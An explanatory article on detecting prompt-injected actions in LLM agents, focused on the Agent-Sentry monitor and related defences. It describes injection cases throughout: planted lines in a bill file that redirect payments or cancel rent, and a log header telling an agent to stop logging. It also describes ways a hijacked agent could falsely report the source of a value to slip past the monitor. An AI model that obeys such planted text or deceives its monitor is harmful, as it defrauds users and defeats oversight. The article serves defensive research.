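# Detecting prompt-injected actions in tool-using LLM agents by learning what benign runs look like

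## What does it mean to bound what an agent normally does?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) operates other software on a user's behalf, for example to read a mailbox, query a database or send a payment. Other people write much of the text the model works from, so anyone who can add text to an inbox, shared file or web page that the agent reads can leave instructions there. The agent may then carry them out with the user's permissions. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

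One defence leaves the model unchanged and checks its actions. A monitor sits between the model and its tools, compares each proposed action with what it has learned from the agent's earlier runs, and blocks the action if it does not fit. *AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of such a monitor, called Agent-Sentry. The team, from the University of Southern California and Washington University in St. Louis, released the paper in March 2026 and has since revised both the design and the data. (AgentSentry, without the hyphen, is an unrelated system from February 2026.) In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the paper among the unrefereed preprints. They advise more caution about findings on runtime enforcement than about findings in areas where the underlying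 papers have been peer reviewed.

### From a request to an action

A tool-using LLM agent consists of an LLM, a system prompt in which the developer describes the agent's job, a set of tools, and scaffolding, the ordinary program code that passes text between them. The model can only produce text, so to open a file or move money it has to write a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The scaffolding recognises the call, runs the tool and appends the result to the text the model has received so far. The model then processes the whole sequence again and produces either another call or a final reply to the user.

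A user asks a banking agent to "Read bills.txt and pay the electricity bill it describes." The model first outputs a call to a file-reading tool to read bills.txt. The scaffolding returns the file's contents, which give a supplier, an amount of €84.20 and an account number ending in 4417. The model then outputs a payment call with that account as the recipient. The bank's software makes the transfer and returns a confirmation, and the model reports the payment to the user. The developer supplied the tools and a job description but didn't program this sequence. The model inferred the order of the calls and copied the account number from the file's contents into the payment call.

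Now suppose someone adds a line to the bottom of the file before the agent opens it, saying that the supplier has changed banks and to use the account ending in 9902 instead. If the model acts on that line, the two runs compare as follows.

| Step | Plain bill | Bill with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Read bills.txt and pay the electricity bill | The same |
| First call | Read bills.txt | The same |
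| Result | €84.20, account ending 4417 | The same, plus a line naming the account ending 9902 |
| Second call | Send €84.20 to 4417 | Send €84.20 to 9902 |

The tools, their order and the amount are the same in both runs. Only the recipient differs, and both times the agent took it from the same file. Sequeira and colleagues use a version of this case to show where a monitor has difficulty, since the added line doesn't change the structure of the payment call. A blanket rule against paying accounts found in files would stop the theft, but it would also block payment of the legitimate bill, even though the user asked the agent to take the details from the file.

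### How planted text becomes an action

The attack is possible because the model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of bills.txt as one long sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to treat a marked passage only as information, so a sentence phrased as an instruction may influence the next tool call wherever it appears in the sequence. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong et al., 2026) distinguishes this indirect prompt injection from the direct form, in which the user types the hostile instructions. In the indirect form, the user is the victim, and the agent fetches the hostile text itself during ordinary work.

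In the Claude Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic counts an injection as successful when the model follows the planted instruction as if the user had given it. Anthropic also points out that an attacker doesn't need to pick a target, because one payload on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. The danger is greatest when an agent can both see private data and act on the user's behalf.

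Injections of this sort are now used outside the laboratory. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), published in December, Alibaba Cloud, an established cloud provider, says it will stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. The prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools for such attacks.

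A second case shows the mechanism more clearly. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security vendor Check Point, describes a company that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. The logs included web request headers, some of which accept free text. In one of these headers, the attackers put an instruction to stop logging traffic from a certain address for the next ten minutes. The agent complied, the attack went unrecorded, and a last hidden message told the agent to resume normal work. The evidence is weaker than in the first case, because Merveille does not name the company and his employer sells protection against such attacks. The story still illustrates that an injected instruction can reach a model through a channel as unlikely as a logged web header.

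Developers now measure how often such instructions succeed, and the best current models resist nearly all single attempts. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the builders chose because they worked across several models. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, but it tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public endpoints, which may include some safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September,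 reports similar or better results than for Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic ran.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of attacks makes a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. For coding tasks, the company therefore used an automated attacker that had refined its methods against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios, and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 in 8,000, but these successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. The test gives the attacker advantages, since real attackers rarely know the target system and risk discovery with each attempt. Still, even when the success rate per attempt is low, the chance that an attack eventually succeeds can be considerable.

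Smaller models do far worse. Zhu and colleagues ran nine open models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, as banking agents in 576 test scenarios. The injection took over the agent in 82% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the model. All nine are older than the frontier models of 2026, and the figures don't measure how vulnerable those newer models are. The figures matter to organisations that run a small model on their own hardware to save money or protect confidential data. The models also gave little warning. In about two thirds of its hijacked runs, Qwen-2.5-14B complied without expressing any doubt in its written reasoning.

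Few specialists expect better models to eliminate prompt injection. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, holds that prevention is impossible in the general case, though defences against specific cases are getting much better. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). Anthropic's strongest protection for browser agents supplements the model with probes that inspect incoming tool results and a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. With both in place, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios; without them, at least one attack on Opus 5 with extended reasoning succeeded in 11 scenarios. A learned bound also acts on outgoing calls, but its limits are learned from the history of one particular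 agent.

### What the monitor learns

Such a monitor relies mainly on two distinctions. The first is between retrieval tools, which only read data, like the file reader in the example, and action tools, which change something outside the agent by, for instance, sending money, deleting a file or posting a message. Agent-Sentry checks only calls to action tools, on the reasoning that retrieval changes only the information the agent has.

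The other distinction concerns who can write the content a retrieval tool returns. An inbox or a web page is an untrusted source, because outsiders control its content. A customer's profile, which only the bank can edit, might count as trusted. Even a bank's own transaction history can contain text from outsiders, because anyone who sends the customer a small payment can usually attach a note to it. Zhu and colleagues include poisoned transaction notes among their attacks. The file reader should also count as untrusted, because bills reach a customer's files from outside. Agent-Sentry fixes each tool's classification before the agent runs, so a mistake carries through to every later decision.

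A trace records the user's prompt and the ordered tool calls, with their arguments and results, from one run. The monitor infers a learned bound, which is the set of tool calls it accepts as normal, from a collection of traces, so the developer does not write this set by hand.

Sequeira and colleagues argue that an agent's normal behaviour can be learned because developers build most agents for a particular job, and an agent with one job repeats itself. They accept that the range of possible behaviour is vast, since ten tools allow 100,000 sequences of five calls, even before counting the arguments, and the model chooses among them afresh for every request. But an email agent that forwards a message will ordinarily read it and then forward it. The agent could also delete the message afterwards, which users seldom want but an attacker would do to steal a message and remove the evidence. Sequeira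 and colleagues compare their approach to the older practice of removing unused code from a program so that attackers can't exploit it.

The argument has two premises, which can fail separately. One is that legitimate runs repeat. This is plausible for a banking agent but not for a general assistant such as Alexa, and Sequeira and colleagues restrict their claim to agents with specific uses. Even a specialised agent will get requests that nobody foresaw. Their example is a customer who asks the banking agent to read a lease and schedule the monthly rent. This is a legitimate use, even though no developer may have planned for that combination and no earlier trace may contain it. A bound that allows only exact repetitions would block it, along with much of what makes an agent more useful than a fixed menu of functions.

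The other premise is that hijacked runs look different from legitimate ones. How far this holds depends on how much detail the monitor records. If it records only which tools the agent uses, or also the order of the calls, both versions of the bills.txt run pass. It could also record where each argument came from, for instance in a provenance graph that links every argument to the step that supplied it. The record would then show that the recipient came from an untrusted file. That is a reason for suspicion, but it applies equally to the genuine bill and the doctored one. The two runs differ only in the account number itself. If the customer has paid this supplier before, earlier traces contain the account ending in 4417 but not the one ending in 9902. If this is the first bill, both accounts are new to the monitor.

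Each refinement lets the monitor catch attacks that a coarser record would miss, but also gives it more reasons to refuse legitimate actions. Traces show what an agent has done, which is evidence of what it should do but not proof. Agent-Sentry therefore uses a structural classifier that can label a call "ambiguous" after judging its place in the run and the origin of its arguments. Ambiguous calls go through further checks, the last of which considers what the user asked for.

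### Whom the monitor trusts

Any security claim depends on a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about who may be hostile. Here the user, the system prompt, the scaffolding and the tools' code are trusted, but retrieved content is not. Sequeira and colleagues assume that the model is not itself malicious, but that an injection can take it over in the middle of a run. A monitor therefore cannot rely on the model's judgement that a payment is in order, because an attacker may already control the model by then.

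Under these assumptions, the attacker can write text into a source that the agent will read, but cannot edit the user's request or the program code. In the bills.txt case, the thief can phrase the added line in any way, such as an apology from the supplier or a notice from the bank, but the new account number still enters the run through the file. Much of the appeal of judging calls by their origin is that the attacker cannot control the route by which the value arrives.

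According to the paper, an attacker may aim for any of several departures from proper behaviour. An injection might push the agent outside its field, as when a banking agent starts handling healthcare questions. It might produce conduct that the developer never intended, such as negotiating with merchants. Or it might cause an ordinary banking action that this user did not request, such as changing a loan payment after the agent notices a rise in salary. The doctored bill belongs to this last category, and it is hard to catch because paying bills is the agent's job.

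The method also assumes that the monitor learns normal behaviour only from runs that no attacker has influenced. If a hijacked payment is labelled benign in the training data, the monitor learns to accept payments like it.

Such a bound does not cover several related problems. An injection may alter only the agent's written reply, for example by making it tell the customer that a fraudulent investment is sound. The agent then makes no action call, so the monitor has nothing to check, although the customer may still lose money by believing the reply. Jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its own rules, are excluded because the user is assumed to be honest. Ambiguous requests are also excluded. If a customer writes "pay the bill" when the file holds two invoices, the agent may pay the wrong one, but no attacker caused the mistake, and a monitor that looks for signs of hijacking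 is not suited to resolving misunderstandings.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor can fail by stopping honest work or by letting an attack through, and the second version of the Agent-Sentry paper gives each failure its own measure. Utility is the share of benign traces that the monitor allows. Attack block rate is the share of malicious traces that it stops at or before the injected action:

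- utility = benign traces allowed ÷ all benign traces
- attack block rate = malicious traces stopped in time ÷ all malicious traces

Suppose a bank tests its monitor on 200 benign runs and 50 runs in which an injection succeeded. The monitor lets 192 of the benign runs finish and interrupts the other 8, so utility is 192 ÷ 200, or 96%. Of the 50 hijacked runs, it stops 45 at or before the fraudulent payment, stops 3 at a later call, and never stops the other 2. The attack block rate is 45 ÷ 50, or 90%, because the 3 late stops count as misses when the money has already gone.

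The unit in both cases is the whole run. A benign run with six harmless actions counts as lost if the monitor flags any one of them, so utility is harder to maintain on long tasks. Many benchmarks instead use "utility" for the share of tasks that an agent completes. That share depends on the model's skill as well as on how readily the monitor flags actions, so it is not comparable with utility as used here.

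The block rate also needs to be read with caution, because Sequeira and colleagues label a trace malicious only if an injection was present and had its intended effect. Runs in which the model saw the injection and ignored it don't count toward the rate. The block rate therefore measures how often the monitor stops a model that has already followed an injection, and a bank would have to combine it with the model's own resistance to estimate its exposure. If 1,000 doctored bills reached a model that follows 3.1% of injections, the single-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol above, the model would attempt about 31 fraudulent payments, and a monitor with a 90% block rate would let roughly 3 of them through. This estimate is rough at best, because it assumes that injections able to deceive a strong model are no harder for the monitor to catch than those in its test set, and an attacker who knows about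 the monitor will look for injections that are harder to catch.

Finally, the "at or before" criterion counts some accidental blocks as successes. If the monitor wrongly objects to a harmless transfer early in a hijacked run, the run ends before the fraudulent payment happens, and the trace counts as a successful block. A monitor that refused every action would therefore reach a block rate of 100%, but any agent whose work consists of actions would have zero utility.

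## How does the monitor know where a value came from?

An agent's scaffolding logs every tool call and result. The log contains the account number in bills.txt and the account number in the payment, but it doesn't record whether the second came from the first. The model writes an argument the same way whether it copied the value from the user's request, took it from a file or invented it. A monitor that judges calls by the origin of their arguments has to get that information another way, and its judgments can't be more reliable than the information it gets.

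### The record of a run

Sequeira and colleagues write a trace as τ = (u, c₁, …, cₙ), where u is the user's prompt and c₁ to cₙ are the tool calls in order. Each call consists of a tool name, a list of arguments and the result. Each argument has a name, a value, the set of sources that supplied the value, and a derivation type. A source is either the prompt or an earlier call. The derivation type is "verbatim" if the agent copied the value, "derived" if the agent worked it out from its sources, and "generated" if the agent composed it. If a customer asks the agent to pay half of an €84.20 bill and add a friendly message, the account number is verbatim, the amount, €42.10, is derived, and the message is generated.

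Suppose the bank's payment tool also takes a short note for the statement, and the agent fills it with the words "electricity bill" from the request. The bills.txt run then has two calls and four arguments.

| Call | Argument | Value | Source | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁, read file | File name | bills.txt | u | Verbatim |
| c₂, send money | Recipient | Account ending 4417 | c₁ | Verbatim |
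| c₂, send money | Amount | €84.20 | c₁ | Verbatim |
| c₂, send money | Note | electricity bill | u | Verbatim |

The provenance graph has one node for the prompt and one for each call, so this run has three nodes. Each source of each argument adds an edge, which runs from the source to the call and has the argument's name as its label:

- u → c₁, "file name", because the user named the file
- c₁ → c₂, "recipient", because the account number stood in the file
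- c₁ → c₂, "amount", for the same reason
- u → c₂, "note", because the wording came from the request

An argument with several sources, such as a total the agent computed from three invoices, gets an edge from each source. If the record names a source that matches no step in the run, the monitor labels it unknown and treats it like hostile content.

The doctored bill produces the same four edges. Some of the monitor's tests use even less detail than the graph holds, because they consider only which tool supplied a value. These tests assign the same origin to a number from a stranger's invoice and one from the customer's own notes if the agent opened both files with the same tool.

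### Counting untrusted steps

A planted value may pass through several documents before it reaches an action. The monitor therefore computes an untrusted hop depth for each argument, which is the length of the longest chain of consecutive untrusted retrievals behind the value. It works backwards from the argument:

- If the source is the prompt or a trusted tool, the depth is 0.
- If the source is an untrusted retrieval, the depth is 1 plus the greatest depth among that retrieval's own arguments.

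If an argument has several sources, the monitor uses the greatest hop depth. In the bills.txt run, the recipient came from the file reader, which is untrusted and adds 1. The file reader's only argument, the file name, came from the prompt and adds 0, so the recipient's hop depth is 1 + 0 = 1.

Now suppose the bill gives the address of a web page with the payment details instead of an account number. The agent reads the file, fetches the page and pays the account it finds there. The web page adds 1. Its address came from the file, which adds another 1, and the file name again came from the prompt, which adds 0. The recipient's hop depth is 1 + (1 + 0) = 2.

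Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of two or more as the sign of a "laundered" injection, one that has passed through several untrusted retrievals before reaching the action. Such a depth isn't proof, since an honest supplier may also put its bank details on a linked page. Depth can't be used to detect the simpler attack on bills.txt, because the genuine account and the thief's account both have a depth of 1.

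Because the definition counts only consecutive untrusted retrievals, a trusted retrieval resets the depth to zero. If the planted line gives a customer number instead of an account, and the agent looks that number up in the bank's own directory, the account comes from a trusted tool at depth 0, even though the attacker chose which entry the agent looked up. That entry could be the attacker's own if they have an account at the same bank.

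### Matching text and asking the agent

The definitions above assume that somebody has filled in the source column. In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the running software logs automatically, links that a model or a person infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. They consider the agent's declarations the weakest evidence. The scaffolding can log that a call happened and what it returned, but a monitor usually depends on inference or declaration to tell where an argument came from.

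The first version of Agent-Sentry inferred where each argument's value came from by searching for it in the prompt and earlier results. It looked for exact matches, matches inside longer passages, and structured values such as email addresses and international bank account numbers. It also used fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences. This method needs only the stored text, so it adds no model calls and doesn't rely on the agent to report sources accurately.

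Text search fails when the agent changes a value before using it. If a bill gives a net price of €70.17 plus 20% tax, the agent correctly pays €84.20, a sum that appears nowhere in the file. A due date of "the last Friday in October" becomes a calendar date with no text in common. The search can also match too many sources. A short number such as 12 turns up in many documents by chance, and if an account number appears in both the request and the file, a match doesn't show which one the agent relied on. With fuzzy matching, an attacker could register an address one letter away from a colleague's, and the search might trace it to the user's prompt.

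In the second version, Sequeira and colleagues have the agent report the links itself. They add fields to the tools so that whenever the model proposes a call, it must also name each argument's sources and derivation type. The agent can now record a computed total as derived from the file. The developer has to be able to change the tool definitions, and the agent writes more text for every call. Once the graph exists, the structural checks take less than 10 milliseconds per run.

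A hijacked model still fills in these fields, so an attacker who can't change how the account number arrived may still be able to change the agent's report of it. Agent-Sentry sends doubtful calls to an LLM judge, a separate model that reviews them. In the judge's instructions, Sequeira and colleagues describe this kind of false report as a known attack pattern: agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read and then claim that the value came from the user. A model may also misreport its sources by mistake.

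The monitor therefore compares the reports with the stored text. Suppose that the agent has followed the planted line and proposes to pay the account ending in 9902. It might give any of several false accounts of where the number came from:

- It names a step that doesn't exist. The monitor classes the source as unknown, which counts against the call.
- It claims to have copied the number from the user's prompt or the customer's profile. The monitor searches that text, doesn't find the number, finds it in bills.txt and raises a warning.
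- It claims to have generated the number and names no source. The hop depth is then 0 by definition, but an agent has no business inventing a recipient's account, and Sequeira and colleagues treat such a claim as a primary sign of injection if benign runs never contain it.

The monitor also counts the arguments whose values appear word for word in any earlier untrusted result, regardless of what the agent reported. This count is one of the structural classifier's 17 features. It excludes values shorter than three characters because they would produce too many chance matches.

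All of these comparisons depend on finding the same string in two places, so they reintroduce the first version's weakness. A planted line could spell the account number out in words, or give its halves in separate sentences for the agent to join. The full number would then not appear in any untrusted text. If the agent also reported that it derived the number from the customer's profile, the check on copied values wouldn't apply, because the agent hadn't claimed to copy it. The classifier could still use other signs of an attack, such as the number's absence from the user's prompt. Sequeira and colleagues tested three standard injection wordings and didn't design any of them to falsify the agent's reports, so their results don't establish how easily an attacker could do so.

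They concede that the checks make the monitor less dependent on the agent's model to report its own sources, but don't remove that dependence. They suggest training the agent's model on clear examples of provenance or using a separate model to track sources.

### Tracking trust during the run

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks where data came from instead of relying on the agent to report it. FIDES labels each piece of data when it enters the run and carries the label along by fixed rules. In the simplest case the label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything made from both is untrusted. A second label, for secrecy, works in a similar way. Tools can label each field of a result separately, so a bank could mark the amount in a transaction record as trusted and the sender's note as untrusted.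 Agent-Sentry can't make that distinction because it classifies whole tools.

The rules are easy to apply until the data reaches the model, because there is no precise way to carry labels through an LLM. FIDES cautiously assumes that every passage in the input may have affected every part of the output. In a basic agent that follows this rule, reading bills.txt makes the whole payment call untrusted, including the note that the agent took from the user's request. If the bank allows payments only in trusted calls, an agent that reads an inbox or a downloaded file cannot pay anyone for the rest of the run.

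To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted results from the model that plans the run. In the bills.txt case, the run would go as follows:

1. The planning model calls the file reader. FIDES stores the contents in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to extract the account number and amount from the variable.
3. FIDES stores the answers in new variables, again out of the planning model's sight.
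4. The planning model calls the payment tool with the variable names as arguments, and FIDES fills in the values just before the call.

The planning model has never read the file, so the planted line can't make it call another tool. FIDES can label the payment call as trusted and the recipient as untrusted without guessing. But the isolated model may still extract the thief's account instead of the genuine one. Either account would be labeled untrusted, so a rule based on the label treats both payments alike.

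The system partly addresses this problem by also tracking how much information an answer can carry. If the isolated model can answer only yes or no, for instance on whether a bill is overdue, the untrusted text can influence later steps by only one bit. A bank might accept that much influence over a payment. An unrestricted string, such as a new account number, gives the attacker far more influence.

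FIDES requires more preparation than a learned monitor. Someone has to label the data sources and write a policy for the tools, and the developer has to replace the loop that runs the agent. If an outsider can write to a source labelled trusted, FIDES passes the wrong label on to later values without warning. If the labels are right, it errs on the side of caution, because it may mark an output as untrusted when the untrusted text had no effect on it. Costa and colleagues point to a less restrictive method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone.

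Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections in areas such as email, travel and banking. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. When it hid the data but did not check policies, practical attacks remained possible. FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent when neither had to obey a policy. When both did, it completed 8% more with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model. Both models are much less capable than those of 2026.

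### Reconstructing the links with another model

A developer who can't rebuild the agent can use a different model to infer the links between an action and the text that led to it. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from ByteDance. The system converts a run into a graph like those used to analyse computer programs, and uses an LLM to infer the links missing from the log. For each proposed action, the LLM receives the system prompt, the user's request, all earlier results and the agent's written reasoning. It returns a list of the passages that contributed to the action, with an explanation.

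AgentArmor's analyser considers the choice of tool separately from the tool's arguments. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send the attendants a reminder, and the agent first looks up their addresses. AgentArmor draws one edge from the user's request to the choice of the email tool and another from the lookup result to the recipient argument. It then assigns each node an integrity level, passes these levels along the edges, and blocks a call if low-integrity data reaches a place that requires a higher level.

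AgentArmor uses a register of tools to supply links that a search of the trace would miss. For example, when an agent copies a software repository from the web, the trace contains the repository's address but may not mention every file the copying tool created. The register records that the new folder came from that address, so if the agent later opens a file in the folder, AgentArmor can treat the contents as coming from the web and not from the user's own disk.

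This method can follow paraphrases and calculations because the analyser interprets the text. It needs a model call for each action, and the input grows as the run goes on. Somebody also has to build and maintain the register, although AgentArmor automates part of that work. The analyser can also misread the run. It reads the attacker's text, so an injection might deceive it as well as the agent. The ByteDance team claims that the system is insensitive to adaptive attacks, but the results on AgentDojo's fixed attack types are weak evidence for that.

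On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the share of successful attacks from 41% to 3%, while the share of completed tasks fell only from 73% to 72%. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, it stopped 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless runs. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 85% and 8%. It caught only 40% of the benchmark's "direct" attacks with GPT-4o and 30% with GPT-4o-mini, though few of these attacks succeeded in the first place.

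These rates describe the whole system, including its register and its rules, so they don't show how often the analyser drew the right edges. AgentArmor may block an attack because of a wrong edge, or miss one even though every edge is correct. Measuring the tracking itself would require comparing the recorded edges with the true ones in runs with known sources. There appears to be no published figure for this kind of accuracy for Agent-Sentry, FIDES or AgentArmor. The gap matters most for Agent-Sentry, because its graph starts from the agent's reports and Sequeira and colleagues give no figure for how often those reports are right. There is also no obvious benchmark to use. Wang and colleagues survey 26 benchmarks and datasets and find none that evaluates a complete chain of provenance.

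### When text changes a decision

Planted text can also change what the agent does without supplying any value. Suppose the customer asks only for a summary of bills.txt, and the file contains a line telling AI assistants to cancel the customer's rent payment first. The agent reads the file (c₁). It then lists the customer's scheduled payments (c₂), which only the customer can edit, and finds the rent under the reference SP-2208. It calls the cancellation tool with that reference (c₃).

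The provenance graph of this run has two edges. One carries the file name from the prompt to c₁, and the other carries the payment reference from c₂ to c₃. No edge leads from bills.txt to the cancellation, and the reference has a hop depth of 0. The call is clean if judged by the origin of its argument, yet the agent would not have made it without the planted line. Security researchers distinguish this influence from data flow, in which a value passes from one place to another, and a graph of copied values records only data flow. Agent-Sentry might still stop the cancellation, since it also considers the order of the calls and, in doubtful cases, the user's request.

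Influence is harder to establish than copying. A monitor can check whether the agent copied a reference by comparing two texts, but to tell whether a line in a file caused a cancellation, it has to know what the agent would have done without that line. Wang and colleagues explain that this can rarely be determined from a log and requires a test, such as running the agent again with the text removed. They also warn against relying on the agent's stated reasons, since a model may act on a passage it never mentions. AgentArmor has this weakness. Its analyser draws edges to the choice of tool, so it could connect bills.txt with the cancellation, but it uses the agent's written reasoning as part of its evidence.

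*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system built around this test. Before deciding about a sensitive call, it checks whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments if the untrusted material behind it were neutral. In the rent example the agent would not, which shows that the file influenced the call. NeuroTaint separately checks the arguments for copied or paraphrased content. It also keeps its labels when the agent stores something in memory, so it can connect an action with a document the agent read in an earlier session.

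FIDES prevents the attack in the rent example by having an isolated model write the summary. That model has no tools, so the planted line can spoil the summary but can't cancel a payment. The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove is narrower, because it concerns secrecy and covers only direct flows of data. It doesn't cover, for example, an agent that posts a public notice only when a confidential file mentions a merger. Anyone who sees the notice learns about the merger, although the agent copied nothing from the file. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee that would also rule out such leaks, but rejected it as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use a public tool afterwards.

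Even a perfect test for influence could not distinguish the two bills. If the monitor neutralises bills.txt, the payment to 4417 disappears just as the payment to 9902 does, because the customer asked the agent to take the details from the file. Removing only the line the thief added would reveal the difference, but the monitor would first have to know which line that was.

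## How does a classifier learn which calls are normal?

The provenance graph describes each proposed call by the tools that ran before it and the origin of its arguments. To assess the call, the monitor must compare this description with calls from earlier runs. The first version of Agent-Sentry looks for the same pattern in stored lists. The second version turns the call into measurements or warning signs, which a trained classifier weighs.

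### Sorting patterns into lists

Sequeira and colleagues call the first version's lists functionality graphs. For each action in a training run, a program notes which retrieval tools ran before it, which actions came earlier, and whether the prompt or a particular tool supplied each argument. Every training run carries a label, benign or attacked, and the program sorts the patterns accordingly:

- Patterns that occur only in benign runs go into the benign graph.
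- Patterns that occur only in attacked runs go into the attack graph.
- Patterns that occur in both go into the ambiguous graph.

When the agent is in use, the monitor allows actions that match the benign graph and blocks those that match the attack graph. It sends ambiguous actions and previously unseen patterns to the LLM judge.

The banking agent in the first version's tests had six retrieval tools and five action tools. These are some of its patterns:

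| Pattern | Occurred in |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a file, then sends money | Benign and attacked runs |
| The agent reads a file, then schedules a payment | Benign and attacked runs |
| The agent takes the new amount of a scheduled payment from a balance lookup | Benign runs only |
| The agent reads a file, then changes the password | Attacked runs only |
| The agent reads a file, then alters a scheduled payment | Attacked runs only |

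The payment in the bills.txt example matches the first row, so it goes to the judge whether or not the bill is genuine. The last row shows how the method can block a legitimate request. A customer might write, "My landlord's letter raises the rent. Read it and change my standing payment." The pattern has occurred only in attacked runs, so the monitor would block the change without consulting the judge.

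Whether a pattern counts as attack-only depends on how Sequeira and colleagues collected the attacks. Their traces extended AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES and AgentArmor. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each user request with each attacker's goal in the same setting. For example, a request to pay a bill from a file may be paired with a planted instruction to send the attacker as much money as possible. Sequeira and colleagues added many attacked runs by splicing. Their software took a benign run up to its first retrieval, inserted an instruction into the result, and attached the calls from another run in which an agent had carried out the same instruction as an ordinary request.

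This produced 5,278 attacked traces and 1,455 benign ones. Since the attacked set is 3.6 times as large, and the procedure can join almost any retrieval to almost any action, some patterns will look malicious only because the benign set happens to lack them.

Even so, many patterns remained ambiguous. With graphs built from all the traces, 62% of banking traces and 70% of those from an agent for the messaging service Slack couldn't be classified by structure alone. For the travel and office agents, the figures were 27% and 23%. The graphs misclassified none of the remaining traces, but this was guaranteed because they were tested on the same traces they were built from, so a pattern in the benign graph couldn't belong to an attacked test run.

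Adding the graphs still improved the judge, reducing the share of attacks it let through from 19.0% to 9.5% and raising the share of benign traces it allowed from 91.0% to 94.6%. This comparison also favours the graphs, because they already contained every pattern in the test.

More data can increase the ambiguity. As the share of traces used for the graphs rose from half to all, the unsettled share of banking traces grew from 48% to 62%, because more patterns appeared on both sides. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The overlap across a whole agent is probably larger, since an attack on one customer may use tools that another customer's legitimate request requires.

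Exact matching also makes the lists brittle. Six retrieval tools can form 64 sets, which gives 320 combinations with five actions, even without counting differences in arguments. An agent that checks the balance before paying a bill produces a different combination from one that pays at once, so the two runs count as unrelated in a lookup, although a person would consider them nearly the same.

### Labelling single actions

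The second version learns from individual actions, so each action needs its own label. A label for the whole run is too coarse because a hijacked agent often does some of the user's work too. For example, it might pay the user's electricity bill and then make the attacker's payment. If both payments were labeled malicious, the classifier would learn to flag the user's bill payment.

AgentDojo provides enough information to label individual calls. Each attacker's goal comes with a sequence of calls that achieves it, and a check on the final state of the simulated bank or mailbox shows whether the attack worked. Comparing the agent's calls with that sequence is usually enough to identify the injected ones. A bank that collected its own traces would have no such sequences for comparison. Its staff would have to determine afterward which payments customers had requested, and any fraud that nobody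 reported would enter the training data as a benign action.

### Seventeen measurements

From each labelled action, the monitor computes 17 features, which are numbers that describe the call without interpreting the retrieved text. They can be sorted into four families:

- The place of the call in the run. These features include its position among the run's actions, the retrievals before it, and whether the action has ever followed the preceding one in benign runs.
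- The sources of its arguments. Here the monitor measures how far the arguments depend on untrusted tools, how many tools supplied them, whether those tools are unusual for the argument, and the hop depth.
- The link to the user's request. These features record which values appear in the prompt.
- The content and derivation of the values. They cover how the agent says it obtained a sensitive argument, whether any text matches patterns typical of sensitive content, and which values also appear in untrusted results.

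In simplified form, the main ones are:

- retrieval novelty = 1 if no benign training run had the same retrievals before this action, otherwise 0
- transition novelty = 1 if this action never followed the preceding action in a benign training run, otherwise 0
- untrusted share = arguments with an untrusted source ÷ all arguments
- prompt share = arguments whose value appears in the prompt ÷ all arguments
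- hop depth of the call = the greatest hop depth among its arguments
- copied values = number of arguments whose value appears word for word in an earlier untrusted result

The two novelty features compare the call with the agent's history. The other four describe the call itself, and the classifier has to learn from the labelled examples which values are suspicious.

Four payments show what these numbers can distinguish. The first two are the payments of the genuine and doctored bills described earlier. For the other two, suppose the customer writes, "Check in bills.txt that the electricity bill is due, then pay €84.20 to the account ending in 4417." The agent makes that payment, but a planted line in the file then causes it to send another €500 to the account ending in 9902, with a note the attacker also supplied.

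| Feature | Delegated, genuine bill | Delegated, doctored bill | Payment the customer specified | Injected second payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position among actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Preceding action | None | None | None | Send money |
| Untrusted share | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 3/3 |
| Prompt share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 0 |
| Hop depth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copied values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

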